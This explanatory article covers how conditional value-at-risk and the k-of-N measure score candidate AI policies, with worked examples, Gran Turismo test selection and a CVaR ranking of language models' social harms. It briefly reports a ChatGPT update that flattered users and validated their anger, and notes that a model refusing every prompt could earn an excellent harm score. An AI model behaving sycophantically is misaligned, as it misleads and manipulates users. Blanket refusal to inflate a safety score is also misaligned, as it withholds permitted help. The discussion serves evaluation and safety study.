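# Choosing a policy to deploy under uncertain test conditions: conditional value-at-risk and k-of-N robustness

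## What is being chosen, and what is uncertain?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) and the k-of-N measure both score a decision by how it turns out when conditions are bad. CVaR is the average outcome within some worst fraction of the possibilities, such as the worst fifth. Financial analysts use it to judge the risk of a portfolio. The k-of-N measure is the average of the k worst outcomes among N possibilities drawn at random. Chen and Bowling proposed it in *Tractable Objectives for Robust Policy Optimization* (2012) for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. Both measures suit someone who must commit to one option before knowing the conditions it will face. Here the option is a trained policy, and committing means deploying it.

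### The decision

A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. This definition is broad enough to cover both a neural network that steers a racing car and a language model whose settings have been fixed. In *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026), each candidate is a combination of a trained model, a system prompt (the standing instructions the model gets before any user writes), a decoding rule (how the model picks each next word) and several smaller choices. Six models, two prompts and two decoding rules give 24 candidates.

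Training tends to leave a developer with several candidate policies to choose from. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Wurman, Barrett and colleagues trained a program, GT Sophy, to drive in a PlayStation racing game and saved a copy of it at regular intervals. Even after further training had stopped improving overall performance, a later copy might be slightly better at passing on a straight and slightly worse in a chicane. To pick one, the team ran each copy in a single race, dropped the weak ones, tested the rest on individual skills, and combined the results in a ranked spreadsheet. A committee used the spreadsheet and videos to draw up a shortlist. The shortlisted copies then raced each other, and the finalists raced human test drivers, whose impressions counted in the final decision.

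A scoring rule turns a table of results into a ranking by an explicit method, whereas the committee used judgement. *Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection* (Morrill, Walsh and colleagues, 2023) defines terms for this, and its main example is an agent for one-on-one races. A *test case* is one condition under which a policy is run and given a number, such as a wet track or a race against a particular opponent. Running every policy on every case fills a *result matrix*, with a row for each test case and a column for each policy. A policy's *test score* is the weighted average of its column, where the weights add up to one and express how much each case counts.

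*Composing Efficient, Robust Tests for Policy Selection (Supplementary Material)* describes how Morrill, Walsh and colleagues filled such a matrix for Gran Turismo. They took 46 policies, of which 43 were saved copies from one training run and three were drivers that come with the game, and ran twenty races for each pairing. Every policy had a column as a candidate and a row as an opponent. The entries are estimates, so a policy with a true win rate of 50% against some opponent will often show 40% or 60% after twenty races.

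### What the developer does not know

If the pool of cases is small and everyone agrees on the weights, the developer can simply compute the policies' test scores and deploy the one that scores highest. Three kinds of uncertainty make the choice harder.

One uncertainty is which conditions deployment will bring, since some of them may have no row in the matrix. GT Sophy had practised against other programs, and according to Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022), races against human testers revealed agents that timidly moved aside when a human car lunged at them from a safe distance. This had not come up in races between AIs. OpenAI had a similar problem, more publicly, with an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the candidate model did well on most offline evaluations and the few users who tried it seemed to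 like it, though some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it, found that it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and began rolling it back within days. None of the evaluations that governed the launch tracked sycophancy, so the matrix had no row for it, and combining the other rows more cautiously would not have supplied one.

OpenAI has since tried to draw its test conditions from deployment. Its technique, Deployment Simulation, removes the old model's reply from recent real conversations and has the candidate model write a new one. Reviewing the new replies reveals new kinds of failure and gives an estimate of how often each will occur, which OpenAI can check against real traffic after release. This narrows the uncertainty about conditions, at least to the extent that future conversations resemble recent ones.

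Another uncertainty is how much each condition should count. In an example from Morrill and colleagues, some test cases penalise a car for leaving the track. The game's designers may later ask for fewer such infractions or decide that riskier driving is more fun, and either decision would change how much weight those cases deserve. Importance also differs from frequency, since a collision with a human player may be rare but still deserve a large share of the test score. Morrill and colleagues hedge by using two sets of weights, one that gives the off-track cases more weight and one that gives them less.

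Which policies a test will measure is also uncertain, because a developer builds the test once and reuses it on every new batch of candidates. In the racing example, one training run produces aggressive, collision-prone drivers and the other produces polite ones, and nobody knows which type will suit the game. A test designed only for polite drivers may measure aggressive ones badly. This uncertainty about future policies matters to whoever designs the test, but it doesn't affect a choice among finished policies.

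An *uncertainty distribution* assigns probabilities to whichever of these possibilities a choice has to withstand. For someone choosing a racing policy, it might give the probability of meeting each opponent online. For test design, Morrill and colleagues define it over pairs, each made up of a policy and a set of weights. Someone has to supply the probabilities, and in their experiments they made every pair equally likely.

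### Average and worst case

Suppose a developer has three policies and ten equally likely test cases, with results from 0 to 100, higher being better.

| Test case | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 (each) | 95 | 80 | 75 |
| 7 | 95 | 78 | 75 |
| 8 | 95 | 76 | 75 |
| 9 | 72 | 40 | 52 |
| 10 | 10 | 70 | 48 |
| **Average** | **84.2** | **74.4** | **70** |
| **Worst case** | **10** | **40** | **48** |

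A has the highest average, 84.2, by almost ten points. A policy that scored 84.2 in every case would have the same average, but A scores 95 in eight cases and 10 in one, and its high scores offset the 10. Whether that is acceptable depends on what a 10 means. Few people would mind if it meant finishing last on one racetrack. Chen and Bowling give a more serious example, a medical treatment policy learned from trial data. Such a policy can have the best expected result and still lead to poor outcomes for a substantial minority of patients.

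A's lead also depends on how the cases are weighted. If the weight on case 10 rises from its present 10% and the other nine cases share the rest equally, B overtakes A at about 23%. A developer who is unsure whether case 10 should get 10% or 25% of the weight therefore can't tell which policy has the better average.

Ranking the policies by their worst result reverses the order, with C first at 48, B second at 40 and A last at 10. This guards against A's 10 but ignores each policy's other nine results. B beats C in nine of the ten cases, by 22 points in case 10, yet ranks below it because of case 9. The ranking also ignores probability, so case 9 would count just as much if it came up once in a million deployments. Chen and Bowling object on these grounds to methods that plan for the worst member of a set of possible worlds, and find that the resulting policies are often overly conservative.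 The ranking also depends on which cases someone happened to include. If an eleventh case were so hard that all three policies got 0, they would tie, even though their results in the first ten cases were unchanged.

B is not first in either ranking. Yet its two weakest results are 40 and 70, compared with 48 and 52 for C and 10 and 72 for A. A developer who worries about bad deployments in general, not only the very worst one, might well prefer B. A rule that favours B for this reason must be based on more than one of each policy's worst results, but fewer than all ten results.

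### Percentiles, and which end is bad

Such a rule uses each policy's results sorted from lowest to highest. A's sorted results are 10, 72, and then eight 95s. If they are laid along a line of length 1, each result takes up a length equal to its probability, which is a tenth here because the ten cases are equally likely. A *percentile* is a position on this line, so A's result is 10 at the 5th percentile and 72 at the 15th. Each policy's results are sorted separately, so the lowest result comes from case 10 for A and C but from case 9 for B.

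The ranking of the three policies depends on the percentile used to compare them. They rank C, B, A at the 5th percentile but A, B, C at the 15th, where the results are 72 for A, 70 for B and 52 for C.

In real candidate pools, too, ranking by the low end of the scores can give a different order from ranking by the average. Shihab and colleagues scored 24 language-model candidates from 0 to 100 on 11 benchmarks, using three other language models as the jury. The candidate with the best average, 82.4, ranked 18th by its 10th percentile, which was 49.6. Another candidate ranked sixth by average, with 78.6, and second by 10th percentile, with 65.1. Choosing the second candidate over the first would lower the average by 3.8 points and raise the 10th percentile by 15.5. Shihab and colleagues warn against reading the jury's scores as measurements of harm to people.

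Much of the literature measures costs or losses instead of scores, so the worst cases are the highest numbers. Subtracting each result in the running example from 100 gives A eight losses of 5, one of 28 and one of 90, and its worst tenth is the 90. The choice between policies stays the same. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) imagine a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 episodes (complete runs of a task) and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost of 10 is well within a budget of 25, but its worst tenth costs four times the budget. The policies they trained show the same pattern. On one simulated navigation task, policies from an algorithm called CPO had an average cost of 19, but an average of 139 over the worst tenth of episodes. These policies were also close to useless, with a return of 2.9 compared with about 25 for the best algorithms,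 so they sacrificed task performance even to keep their average cost within budget.

Notation for the worst fraction also varies. Here η is the fraction that counts as worst, so η = 0.1 means the worst tenth and η = 1 gives the plain average. *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?* (2026) uses losses and labels the level by the fraction it leaves out, so its level of 0.95 refers to the worst 5% (η = 0.05) and its level of 0 is the plain average. A reader who mistakes a "95%" of this kind for another source's η will be looking at the worst 95% of the distribution instead of the worst 5%.

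### Two uses of the same criteria

In the running example, a bad case is one in which a policy performs badly. Chen and Bowling's tail criteria score a policy on its bad cases in this sense. Their possibilities are versions of the world that the policy may face, and a policy scores well if it does tolerably well in the versions that suit it least.

Morrill and colleagues use the criteria to choose a short test for policies. Racing one new candidate twenty times against each of the 46 Gran Turismo opponents takes 920 races, while a test with two opponents takes 40. Their algorithm, RPOSST, selects and weights a few test cases so that scores on the short test stay close to scores on the full one. Here a bad case is a policy, or a set of weights, for which the two scores are far apart.

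Suppose the developer keeps only cases 1 and 10 from the table. With equal weights, A gets 52.5, B gets 75 and C gets 61.5. B's score is almost the same as in the full test, but A's is 31.7 points too low, and A drops from first place to last. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the scores become 86.5, 79 and 72.3. The largest error is then 4.6 points, and the order matches the full test.

Here, accuracy means only that a short test matches the full test. The better short test ranks A first because A has the highest average on the full test, even though A scores 10 in one case out of ten. A developer can therefore use a short test whose errors are small in even the least favourable cases and still deploy a policy that sometimes fails badly. To avoid this, the developer needs to apply a tail criterion to the policy's own results.

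## How does conditional value-at-risk score a policy?

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) developed from an older measure, *value-at-risk* (VaR). VaR is a single percentile, the policy's result at the boundary of the worst fraction η of cases. CVaR is the average result within that fraction. The two measures lead to different choices in the running example.

### The boundary and the average below it

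Let η be 0.2. The ten test cases are equally likely, so the worst fifth of a policy's results consists of its two lowest. VaR is the higher of the two, and CVaR is their average.

| Policy | Two lowest results | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 72 | **72** | 41 |
| B | 40, 70 | 70 | **55** |
| C | 48, 52 | 52 | 50 |

A developer who went by VaR would deploy A. One who went by CVaR would deploy B and rank A last.

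The disagreement comes from A's 10 in case 10. Any score below 72 in that case would leave A's VaR at 72, but its CVaR would be 36 if the score were 0 and 71.5 if it were 71. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, count this among VaR's most serious faults, since a bank can't tell from VaR whether the losses past the boundary are slightly worse or overwhelming. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, similarly find it strange that risk managers mostly asked "what is the smallest loss in our worst cases?", which VaR answers, rather than "what is the average loss in our worst cases?", which CVaR answers.

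*Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) defines VaR and CVaR in terms of losses. VaR at a level such as 80% is the lowest amount that the loss will not exceed with that probability, and CVaR is the average loss beyond that amount. Policy A's two largest losses, 90 and 28, average 59, which is 100 minus its CVaR of 41, so the two versions of CVaR are exactly equivalent.

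Converting VaR from losses to scores is less straightforward here, because the boundary of the worst fifth falls exactly between the second and third lowest results, and either could serve as the VaR. The table uses the lower score, but the definition for losses picks the smaller loss, which corresponds to the higher score. For A, that is a loss of 5, or a score of 95. With that convention, the three VaRs are 95, 76 and 75. A still comes first, and the CVaRs are unchanged.

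### When the cutoff falls on a lump of probability

Now let η be 0.25. The worst quarter of ten cases is two and a half cases, so we have to decide how to count half a case. The problem looks worse for A, because the cutoff falls at its third-lowest result, 95, and eight cases with 80% of the total probability share that result.

CVaR counts only as much of the lump as it takes to fill the quarter. A's two lowest results fill 0.2, so the lump supplies the other 0.05:

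(0.1 × 10 + 0.1 × 72 + 0.05 × 95) / 0.25 = 51.8

B gets 59.2 and C gets 55 by the same calculation. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, give a general definition that suits scores, since in their notation low values are the bad ones. Write X for the policy's result in a random case and v for its VaR. Then

CVaR = ( E[X; X ≤ v] − v × (P(X ≤ v) − η) ) / η

The first term adds up every result no higher than v, each multiplied by its probability. The second subtracts v times the amount by which the total probability of those results exceeds η. For A, the first term is 84.2 and the excess probability is 0.75, so subtracting 0.75 × 95 leaves 12.95. Dividing by 0.25 gives 51.8 again.

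Petrik (2023) warns in *Safe RL*, a set of lecture slides on risk in reinforcement learning, that averaging every result at or below VaR is wrong for discrete results. At η = 0.25, policy A's VaR is 95 and all ten of its results are at or below 95, so this method gives their plain average, 84.2. That would rank A above C (70) and B (62), but the correct calculation ranks it last. Averaging only the results strictly below VaR gives A 41, which is too low because it leaves out the last 0.05 of probability.

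Splitting the lump also keeps the score steady when η changes a little. When η rises just above 0.2, A's VaR jumps from 72 to 95, while its CVaR rises only slightly from 41. The same splitting works for losses. *CVaR Proxies for Minimizing Scenario-Based Value-at-Risk* (Mausser and Romanko, 2014) gives an example in which the three largest of 100 losses are 0.50, 0.44 and 0.42. The worst 2.5% consists of the two largest losses and half of the third, and its average is 0.46.

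### The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula

The definition needs VaR before it can produce CVaR. In their 1999 paper Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that needs no cutoff in advance. They wrote it for losses, as a minimum. For scores it becomes a maximum:

CVaR = max over z of { z − E[(z − X)⁺] / η }

Here z is a trial cutoff, which can be any number. The expression (z − X)⁺ is the shortfall, meaning how far the result X falls below z, and it is zero if X is above z. E averages the shortfall over all cases, including the many where it is zero. Dividing by η scales that average up, so that a smaller η makes each point of shortfall more costly. For policy A at η = 0.2:

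| Trial cutoff z | Average shortfall | Divided by 0.2 | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 4 | 20 | 30 |
| 72 | 6.2 | 31 | **41** |
| 95 | 10.8 | 54 | **41** |
| 100 | 15.8 | 79 | 21 |

The maximum is 41, as before. Raising z by one point adds one to the first term but adds a point of shortfall in every case below z. Between 10 and 72, only one case in ten lies below z, so the penalty grows by 0.1 / 0.2, or half a point, and the value rises by the other half. Between 72 and 95, two cases lie below z, and the gain and the penalty cancel. Above 95, all ten do, and the value drops by four points for each point of z. The best z is therefore the point with a fraction η of the probability below it, which is VaR. The value is flat from 72 to 95, and either endpoint could serve as A's VaR.

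Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 proof assumed that losses have no lumps of probability. Their 2002 paper removed that assumption and showed that the formula gives CVaR with any lump split correctly. No such formula exists for either of the shortcuts.

With three policies and ten cases, sorting the results is quicker than using the formula. The formula is more useful when there are too many policies to list, because a computer can adjust the policy and z together, whereas searching directly for the best percentile is hard.

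### The worst reweighting of the cases

CVaR is also the lowest average an opponent can give a policy by changing the probabilities of the test cases, if no case's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/η. This second meaning is more relevant to a developer who doubts the original probabilities.

At η = 0.2 the factor is 5, so a case that started at 10% can go up to 50%. The opponent's best move against A is to put 50% on case 10 and 50% on case 9, which lowers the average to 41. At η = 0.25 the limit is 40%, so the opponent puts 40% on each of those two cases and the remaining 20% on cases where A scores 95, for an average of 51.8. Filling the worst cases first, up to the limit, uses exactly the worst fraction η of the original probability, so the two meanings always agree.

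This also places CVaR between the plain average and the worst case. When η is 1, the opponent cannot change the weights, so the score is the average. When η is 0.1 or less, the opponent can put all the weight on the worst of the ten cases, so the score is the policy's worst result.

*Distributionally robust optimisation* means choosing the option with the best average under the least favourable of a set of probability distributions. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Is a Multi-Objective Problem*, compare several ways of choosing the set, and link CVaR to sets that limit how far any probability may rise relative to its starting value. They warn that different sets can lead to conflicting decisions, and that a badly chosen set can make a decision more sensitive to errors than using the average would.

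The developer could not say whether case 10 deserves 10% or 25% of the weight, and CVaR at η = 0.2 gives a guarantee that covers both. B will average at least 55 and A at least 41 as long as no case has more than 50% of the weight. The guarantee holds whether the weights changed because some conditions became more frequent or because someone decided they were more important. It does not mean that B beats A under every such weighting, because the opponent picks the worst weights for each policy separately. Under equal weights, A has the better average.

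This protection is limited because the cap is a multiple of each condition's starting probability. A condition that the developer put at one in a thousand can rise only to one in 200 at η = 0.2. A condition with no row in the matrix, as was the case for sycophancy at OpenAI, starts at zero and stays there for any η. Reweighting also leaves the scores themselves unchanged, so if B's 70 in case 10 came from a few lucky runs and its true score is 30, reweighting will not reveal the error.

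### Coherence, and why finance moved beyond VaR

By the late 1990s VaR was the standard measure of risk at banks and had found its way into industry regulations. According to Acerbi and Tasche, two papers by Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath, in 1997 and 1999, then asked for the first time what properties a sensible measure of risk should have. They called a measure *coherent* if it had four of them. In terms of losses:

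- A position that never loses money has no positive risk.
- Adding a sure gain of some amount lowers the risk by that amount.
- Doubling a position doubles its risk.
- The risk of two positions together is at most the sum of their separate risks, a property called *subadditivity*.

VaR lacks the last property. Suppose a bank has two branches and there are ten equally likely scenarios. The first branch loses 100 in scenario 1 only, and the second loses 100 in scenario 2 only. At η = 0.15, each branch has a VaR of 0, because its one bad scenario has a probability of 10%, which is less than 15%. The whole bank loses 100 with a probability of 20%, which is more than 15%, so its VaR is 100. A regulator who added up the branches' VaRs would conclude that the bank needs no capital. The CVaR of each branch is 66.7, and that of the whole bank is 100, which is below the branches' sum of 133.3.

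Rockafellar and Uryasev's 1999 paper came out of this debate, although they note that researchers in stochastic programming (optimisation with random quantities) had already used similar measures. They tested their method on a portfolio of large-company shares, government bonds and small-company shares, and expected it to be useful outside finance too. Acerbi and Tasche arrived at the same quantity under the name *expected shortfall*. In their 2002 paper, they prove that it is coherent and show that it is identical to conditional value-at-risk.

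Acerbi and Tasche refuse to call anything a "risk measure" unless it is coherent. That is a strong position when the task is to pick one policy from a short list, since nobody is adding policies together. In that setting, the more pressing objection to VaR is that it ignores A's 10. Subadditivity matters when a developer splits traffic between policies. Together with the doubling rule, it ensures that a blend's CVaR is never worse than the weighted average of its parts' CVaRs.

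### Ranking language models by their worst prompts

*SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, January 2026) applied CVaR to the social harms of eleven language models from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered the same 901 socially sensitive prompts. The judges were GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last two were also among the models under test, which is not ideal. The judges assessed each answer without being told which model had written it. Their assessments gave the answer a harm score h from 0 to 1 for each of bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims.

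A prompt's *log-risk* is the sum of −log(1 − h) over the four scores h. An h of 0.5 adds 0.69 and an h of 0.9 adds 2.3, so severe failures count heavily. A model's main score is the CVaR of its log-risk at η = 0.05, which is the average over its worst 45 or so prompts, and lower is better.

| Model | Mean log-risk | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 |
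| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.868 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.895 |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.286 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.735 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.988 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.934 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 |

The models are in the same order in both columns, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro swap places. Those two are nearly tied on the mean, and their 95% confidence intervals for CVaR overlap (3.30 to 4.25 and 3.15 to 3.83).

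Abhishek and colleagues' figures don't support their bolder conclusion that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail. Among models whose means are within 10% of each other, the largest gap in CVaR is about 13%. gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat rank seventh and eighth on both measures, although the paper describes their order as flipping between the two. Relative differences between the models are also smaller in the tail, since the highest mean is about 14 times the lowest and the highest CVaR is only five times the lowest.

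A tail score changes a decision when one candidate does better on typical cases and another on bad ones, as with A and B. These eleven models mostly don't present that trade-off, because the ones with more harm on average also have more in their worst answers. Abhishek and colleagues suggest setting a ceiling on CVaR to exclude models with an unacceptable tail. The first five models in the table would pass a CVaR ceiling of 4, and the same five would pass a ceiling of 0.6 on mean harm.

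The choice of judges affected the ranking more than the choice between mean and tail did. Leaving out either the Claude judge or the Gemini judge reversed three of the 55 pairs in the CVaR ranking, while switching from the mean to CVaR reversed only one. A model can also get a low log-risk by refusing or deflecting, so one that declined every prompt could get an excellent tail score.

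## How does the k-of-N measure score a policy, and why does it approach CVaR as N grows?

Where CVaR takes a fixed worst fraction of the distribution, the k-of-N measure reaches the bad cases by sampling. It has two whole-number settings, N and k, with k no larger than N, and Chen and Bowling define it through a procedure:

1. Draw N cases independently from the uncertainty distribution.
2. Run the policy on all N and keep the k results that are worst for that policy.
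3. Average those k results.

The policy's score is the expected value of this average, the mean you would get over many repetitions of the procedure. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a version in which the last step picks one of the k results at random instead of averaging them, which gives the same expected value.

Take the 1-of-5 measure and policy A from the running example, with its eight 95s, its 72 in case 9 and its 10 in case 10. Five independent draws all miss case 10 with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.5905, so the lowest result is 10 with probability 0.4095. They miss both bad cases with probability 0.8⁵, or 0.3277, and then the lowest result is 95. In the remaining 0.2628 it is 72. A's score is

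0.4095 × 10 + 0.2628 × 72 + 0.3277 × 95 = 54.1

The same calculation gives 60.2 for B and 57.9 for C. CVaR at η = 0.2 also ranks the policies B, C, A, but with lower scores (55, 50 and 41) and wider gaps. C leads A by 9 points on CVaR and by 3.8 on 1-of-5.

A single run of the procedure gives a poor estimate of the score. One run of 1-of-5 gives A a 10, a 72 or a 95, so a developer who can only sample has to repeat the procedure many times and average the results. Under 2-of-10, A gets 49.2 instead of its CVaR of 41, because the ten draws are independent and can repeat cases, so they miss case 10 in 35% of runs.

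### Percentile measures

Chen and Bowling present k-of-N as one member of a large family. A *percentile measure* spreads a total weight of 1 over the percentiles from 0 to 1 and scores a policy by the weighted average of its results at those percentiles. If q(x) is the policy's result at percentile x and w(x) is the weight there, then

score = ∫ q(x) w(x) dx, with x running from 0 to 1

Several familiar criteria belong to the family:

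| Where the weight goes | Resulting score |
|---|---|
| Equally on every percentile | Plain average |
| All on the single percentile η | VaR |
| All on percentile 0 | Worst case |
| Equally on percentiles up to η, none above | CVaR |

For CVaR at η = 0.2, the weight is a step: 5 from percentile 0 to 0.2, and zero above that. The height is 5 because the total weight must be 1, and 5 × 0.2 = 1. For VaR, the weight is a spike at a single percentile, with no weight on lower percentiles.

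Chen and Bowling see little reason to limit the weights to steps and spikes. In the k-of-N measures, the weights decrease gradually as results improve, so bad results count most but better ones still count.

### The weight that k-of-N puts on each percentile

The derivation first turns each draw into a percentile. Drawing a random case is equivalent to choosing a uniformly random point on a line where the policy's results are sorted from worst on the left to best on the right, then reading off the result at that point. Cases with the same score form one continuous stretch of the line, and ties between draws that land there can be broken in any way.

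Now suppose one of the N draws lands at position x. It is among the k worst if at most k − 1 of the other N − 1 draws land to its left. Each of them does so with probability x, independently of the rest, so the number that do has a binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of successes in a fixed number of independent tries). A draw that makes it into the worst k contributes 1/k of its result to the average, and any of the N draws could be the one at x. Therefore

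w(x) = (N/k) × P( Binomial(N − 1, x) ≤ k − 1 )

For 1-of-5 this is 5(1 − x)⁴, which starts at 5 for the very worst results and falls smoothly to zero for the best.

Chen and Bowling give the weight as w(x) ∝ 1 − I_x(k, N − k), where I is the regularised incomplete beta function, available in most statistical software. I_x(k, N − k) is the probability that at least k of N − 1 draws land below x, so their formula matches the binomial one once it is multiplied by N/k. The binomial version also covers k = N, where the beta function's second argument would be zero and the function is undefined. In that case, the probability that at most N − 1 of the other N − 1 draws land below x is 1, so the weight is 1 everywhere and the score is the plain average.

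### Changing k and N

Raising N while k stays the same puts more weight on the worst results. The lowest of N draws falls on average at the 1/(N + 1) quantile, so 1-of-5 centres on about the 17th percentile and 1-of-50 on about the 2nd. Under 1-of-50 the three policies score 48.0 (C), 40.2 (B) and 10.3 (A), almost exactly their worst results. For any fixed k, the score approaches the worst case as N grows further. Raising k towards N moves the score towards the average, which it reaches when k = N.

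In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) used k and N to adjust how cautious a policy was. They trained an ensemble of neural networks to predict the reward for each of eleven actions when shown a handwritten digit. Naming the digit correctly earned 1, and the eleventh action, asking for help, always earned 0.25. They then showed the system pictures of clothing, on which the networks disagreed about every action except asking for help. The algorithm treated each network's predictions as one case, repeatedly drew N cases, and improved the policy under the k least favourable.

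The same k and N can produce very different amounts of caution, depending on what counts as one case. When each image was treated as a separate problem, the 1-of-20 policy asked for help on 89% of the clothing images but only 2% of ordinary digits. A policy that used a single network asked for help on less than 2% of the clothing images. When one policy had to cover all the clothing images together, the 1-of-20 figure fell to 29%. The k worst networks were then chosen by their average over thousands of images, and a network that is far too pessimistic about one image may be about right on another.

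The k-of-N measure approaches CVaR only if k grows with N so that k/N stays equal to η. The table shows three measures with k/N = 0.2.

| Measure | Weight at 10th percentile | Weight at 20th | Weight at 30th | Total weight above the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 3.28 | 2.05 | 1.20 | 32.8% |
| 10-of-50 | 4.89 | 2.36 | 0.24 | 11.2% |
| 100-of-500 | 5.00 | 2.46 | 0.00 | 3.6% |
| CVaR, η = 0.2 | 5 | edge of the step | 0 | 0% |

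The law of large numbers explains the pattern. In a large sample, the share of draws that land below x is close to x. Under 10-of-50, a draw at the 10th percentile has, on average, about five of the other 49 draws below it. It is among the worst ten unless at least ten draws land below it, which is rare. A draw at the 30th percentile has about fifteen below it on average, so it is seldom among the worst ten. Under 100-of-500, the first draw is almost certainly among the worst 100 and the second almost certainly isn't. As N grows with k/N fixed at 0.2, the probability in the formula goes to 1 for every x below 0.2 and to 0 for every x above it. The factor N/k stays at 5, so the weight becomes a step of height 5 that ends at 0.2. At exactly x = 0.2 the probability stays near one half, but a single point doesn't affect the score.

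The last column below shows the score that the weights give a policy whose results are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The i-th lowest of N draws from this policy averages i/(N + 1), so the policy's k-of-N score is (k + 1) / (2(N + 1)).

| Measure | A | B | C | Even spread from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 54.1 | 60.2 | 57.9 | 0.167 |
| 10-of-50 | 43.7 | 55.7 | 52.6 | 0.108 |
| 100-of-500 | 41.8 | 55.2 | 50.8 | 0.101 |
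| CVaR, η = 0.2 | 41 | 55 | 50 | 0.1 |

Optimising for two measures with the same ratio can also produce different policies. Chen and Bowling tested this on a simplified model of diabetes care, in which a patient injects one of three levels of insulin at each of three daily meals. The model was uncertain about how blood glucose responds and how good each glucose level is for the patient. They found the best policies for 1-of-5 and 10-of-50 and ran both on more than 10,000 sampled versions of the model. The 10-of-50 policy did slightly better than the 1-of-5 policy in the worst 20% of versions but gave up more performance in the rest. This fits the weights, because 1-of-5 puts a third of its weight above the worst fifth, so improving results there raises a policy's 1-of-5 score.

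Acerbi and Tasche had already proved a closely related limit in their 2002 paper, for any distribution with a finite average. As a sample grows, the average of its worst fraction η converges to CVaR with probability 1, and so does the expected value of that average, which is the k-of-N score. A single percentile of the sample need not converge. For example, exactly 20% of A's probability lies at 72 or below, and the next result up is 95. The result at the 20% mark therefore keeps switching between 72 and 95 however large the sample gets, depending on whether slightly more or slightly less than a fifth of the draws came from the two bad cases. The average below the mark is more stable because one result more or less changes it very little in a large sample.

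### An average of CVaRs

The limit also follows from a second argument, implicit in Chen and Bowling's proof. Assume k is less than N, and let L be the position on the line of the (k + 1)-th worst draw. The k draws below it are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and L, so their expected average is the policy's average result over the worst fraction L. That is CVaR at level L. Since L varies from sample to sample,

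k-of-N score = E[ CVaR at level L ], where L has a Beta(k + 1, N − k) distribution

Beta distributions are a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1, and this one describes the position of the (k + 1)-th lowest of N random points. Under 1-of-5, L has a mean of 0.333 and a standard deviation of 0.178, so the score mixes CVaRs at very different levels. Under 10-of-50, the mean is 0.216 and the standard deviation is 0.057. Under 100-of-500, they are 0.202 and 0.018. CVaR changes only gradually with its level, so as L concentrates near 0.2, the mixture approaches CVaR at 0.2.

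The k-of-N measure appeared in finance before it appeared in reinforcement learning. Cherny and Madan introduced it as Beta V@R in *Coherent measurement of factor risks* (2006). They defined it as an average of CVaRs with beta-distributed levels, then proved that for whole-number parameters it equals the expected average of the k worst of N draws. This makes k-of-N coherent, because CVaR has all four properties of coherence at every level and averaging preserves them.

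Cherny and Madan argue that such a measure is better than CVaR, which at a fixed level depends only on the tail. Suppose a fourth policy, D, has the same two worst results as B, 40 and 70, but scores 71 in the other eight cases, where B scores between 76 and 80. CVaR at η = 0.2 gives both policies 55. Under 1-of-5, B gets 60.2 and D gets 58.0, so B ranks higher, as almost anyone would want.

But the same weight above the tail also lets good results offset bad ones, as the plain average does. A's score rises 13.1 points when 1-of-5 replaces CVaR, while B's rises only 5.2, because just past the worst fifth A's results jump from 72 to 95 and B's rise only from 70 to 76. Cherny and Madan's argument is persuasive when two policies have similar tails, but less so for a developer who wants to know whether a policy meets a minimum standard for the worst fifth of cases. That developer could use CVaR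 to check the standard and the plain average to choose among the policies that pass.

### How large the error can be

The distance between a k-of-N score and CVaR depends on how much weight lies above η = k/N. To bound that weight, look again at the condition that at most k − 1 of the other N − 1 draws land below x. It holds exactly when the k-th worst of those N − 1 draws lands above x. If V is the position of that draw, then

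w(x) = P(V > x) / η

The total weight above η is the area under this curve from η to 1. That area is 1/η times the average amount by which V exceeds η, counting the excess as zero when V is below η.

V has a Beta(k, N − k) distribution. Its mean is exactly k/N, or η, and its standard deviation is √(η(1 − η)/(N + 1)). Because the mean is η, V's excesses over η balance its shortfalls, so the average excess is half the average distance between V and η. The average distance can't be larger than the standard deviation. Dividing half the standard deviation by η gives

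weight above η ≤ ½ √( (1 − η) / (η(N + 1)) )

CVaR has this weight inside the worst fraction η instead. Moving it there changes the score by at most the weight times the range of the policy's results, from lowest to highest. Hence

difference between k-of-N and CVaR ≤ (range / 2) × √( (1 − η) / (η(N + 1)) )

At η = 0.2, the bound is 41% of the range for N = 5, 14% for N = 50 and 4.5% for N = 500. Halving it takes about four times as many draws. Smaller tails also need more draws, with η = 0.01 requiring about 25 times as many as η = 0.2 for the same bound.

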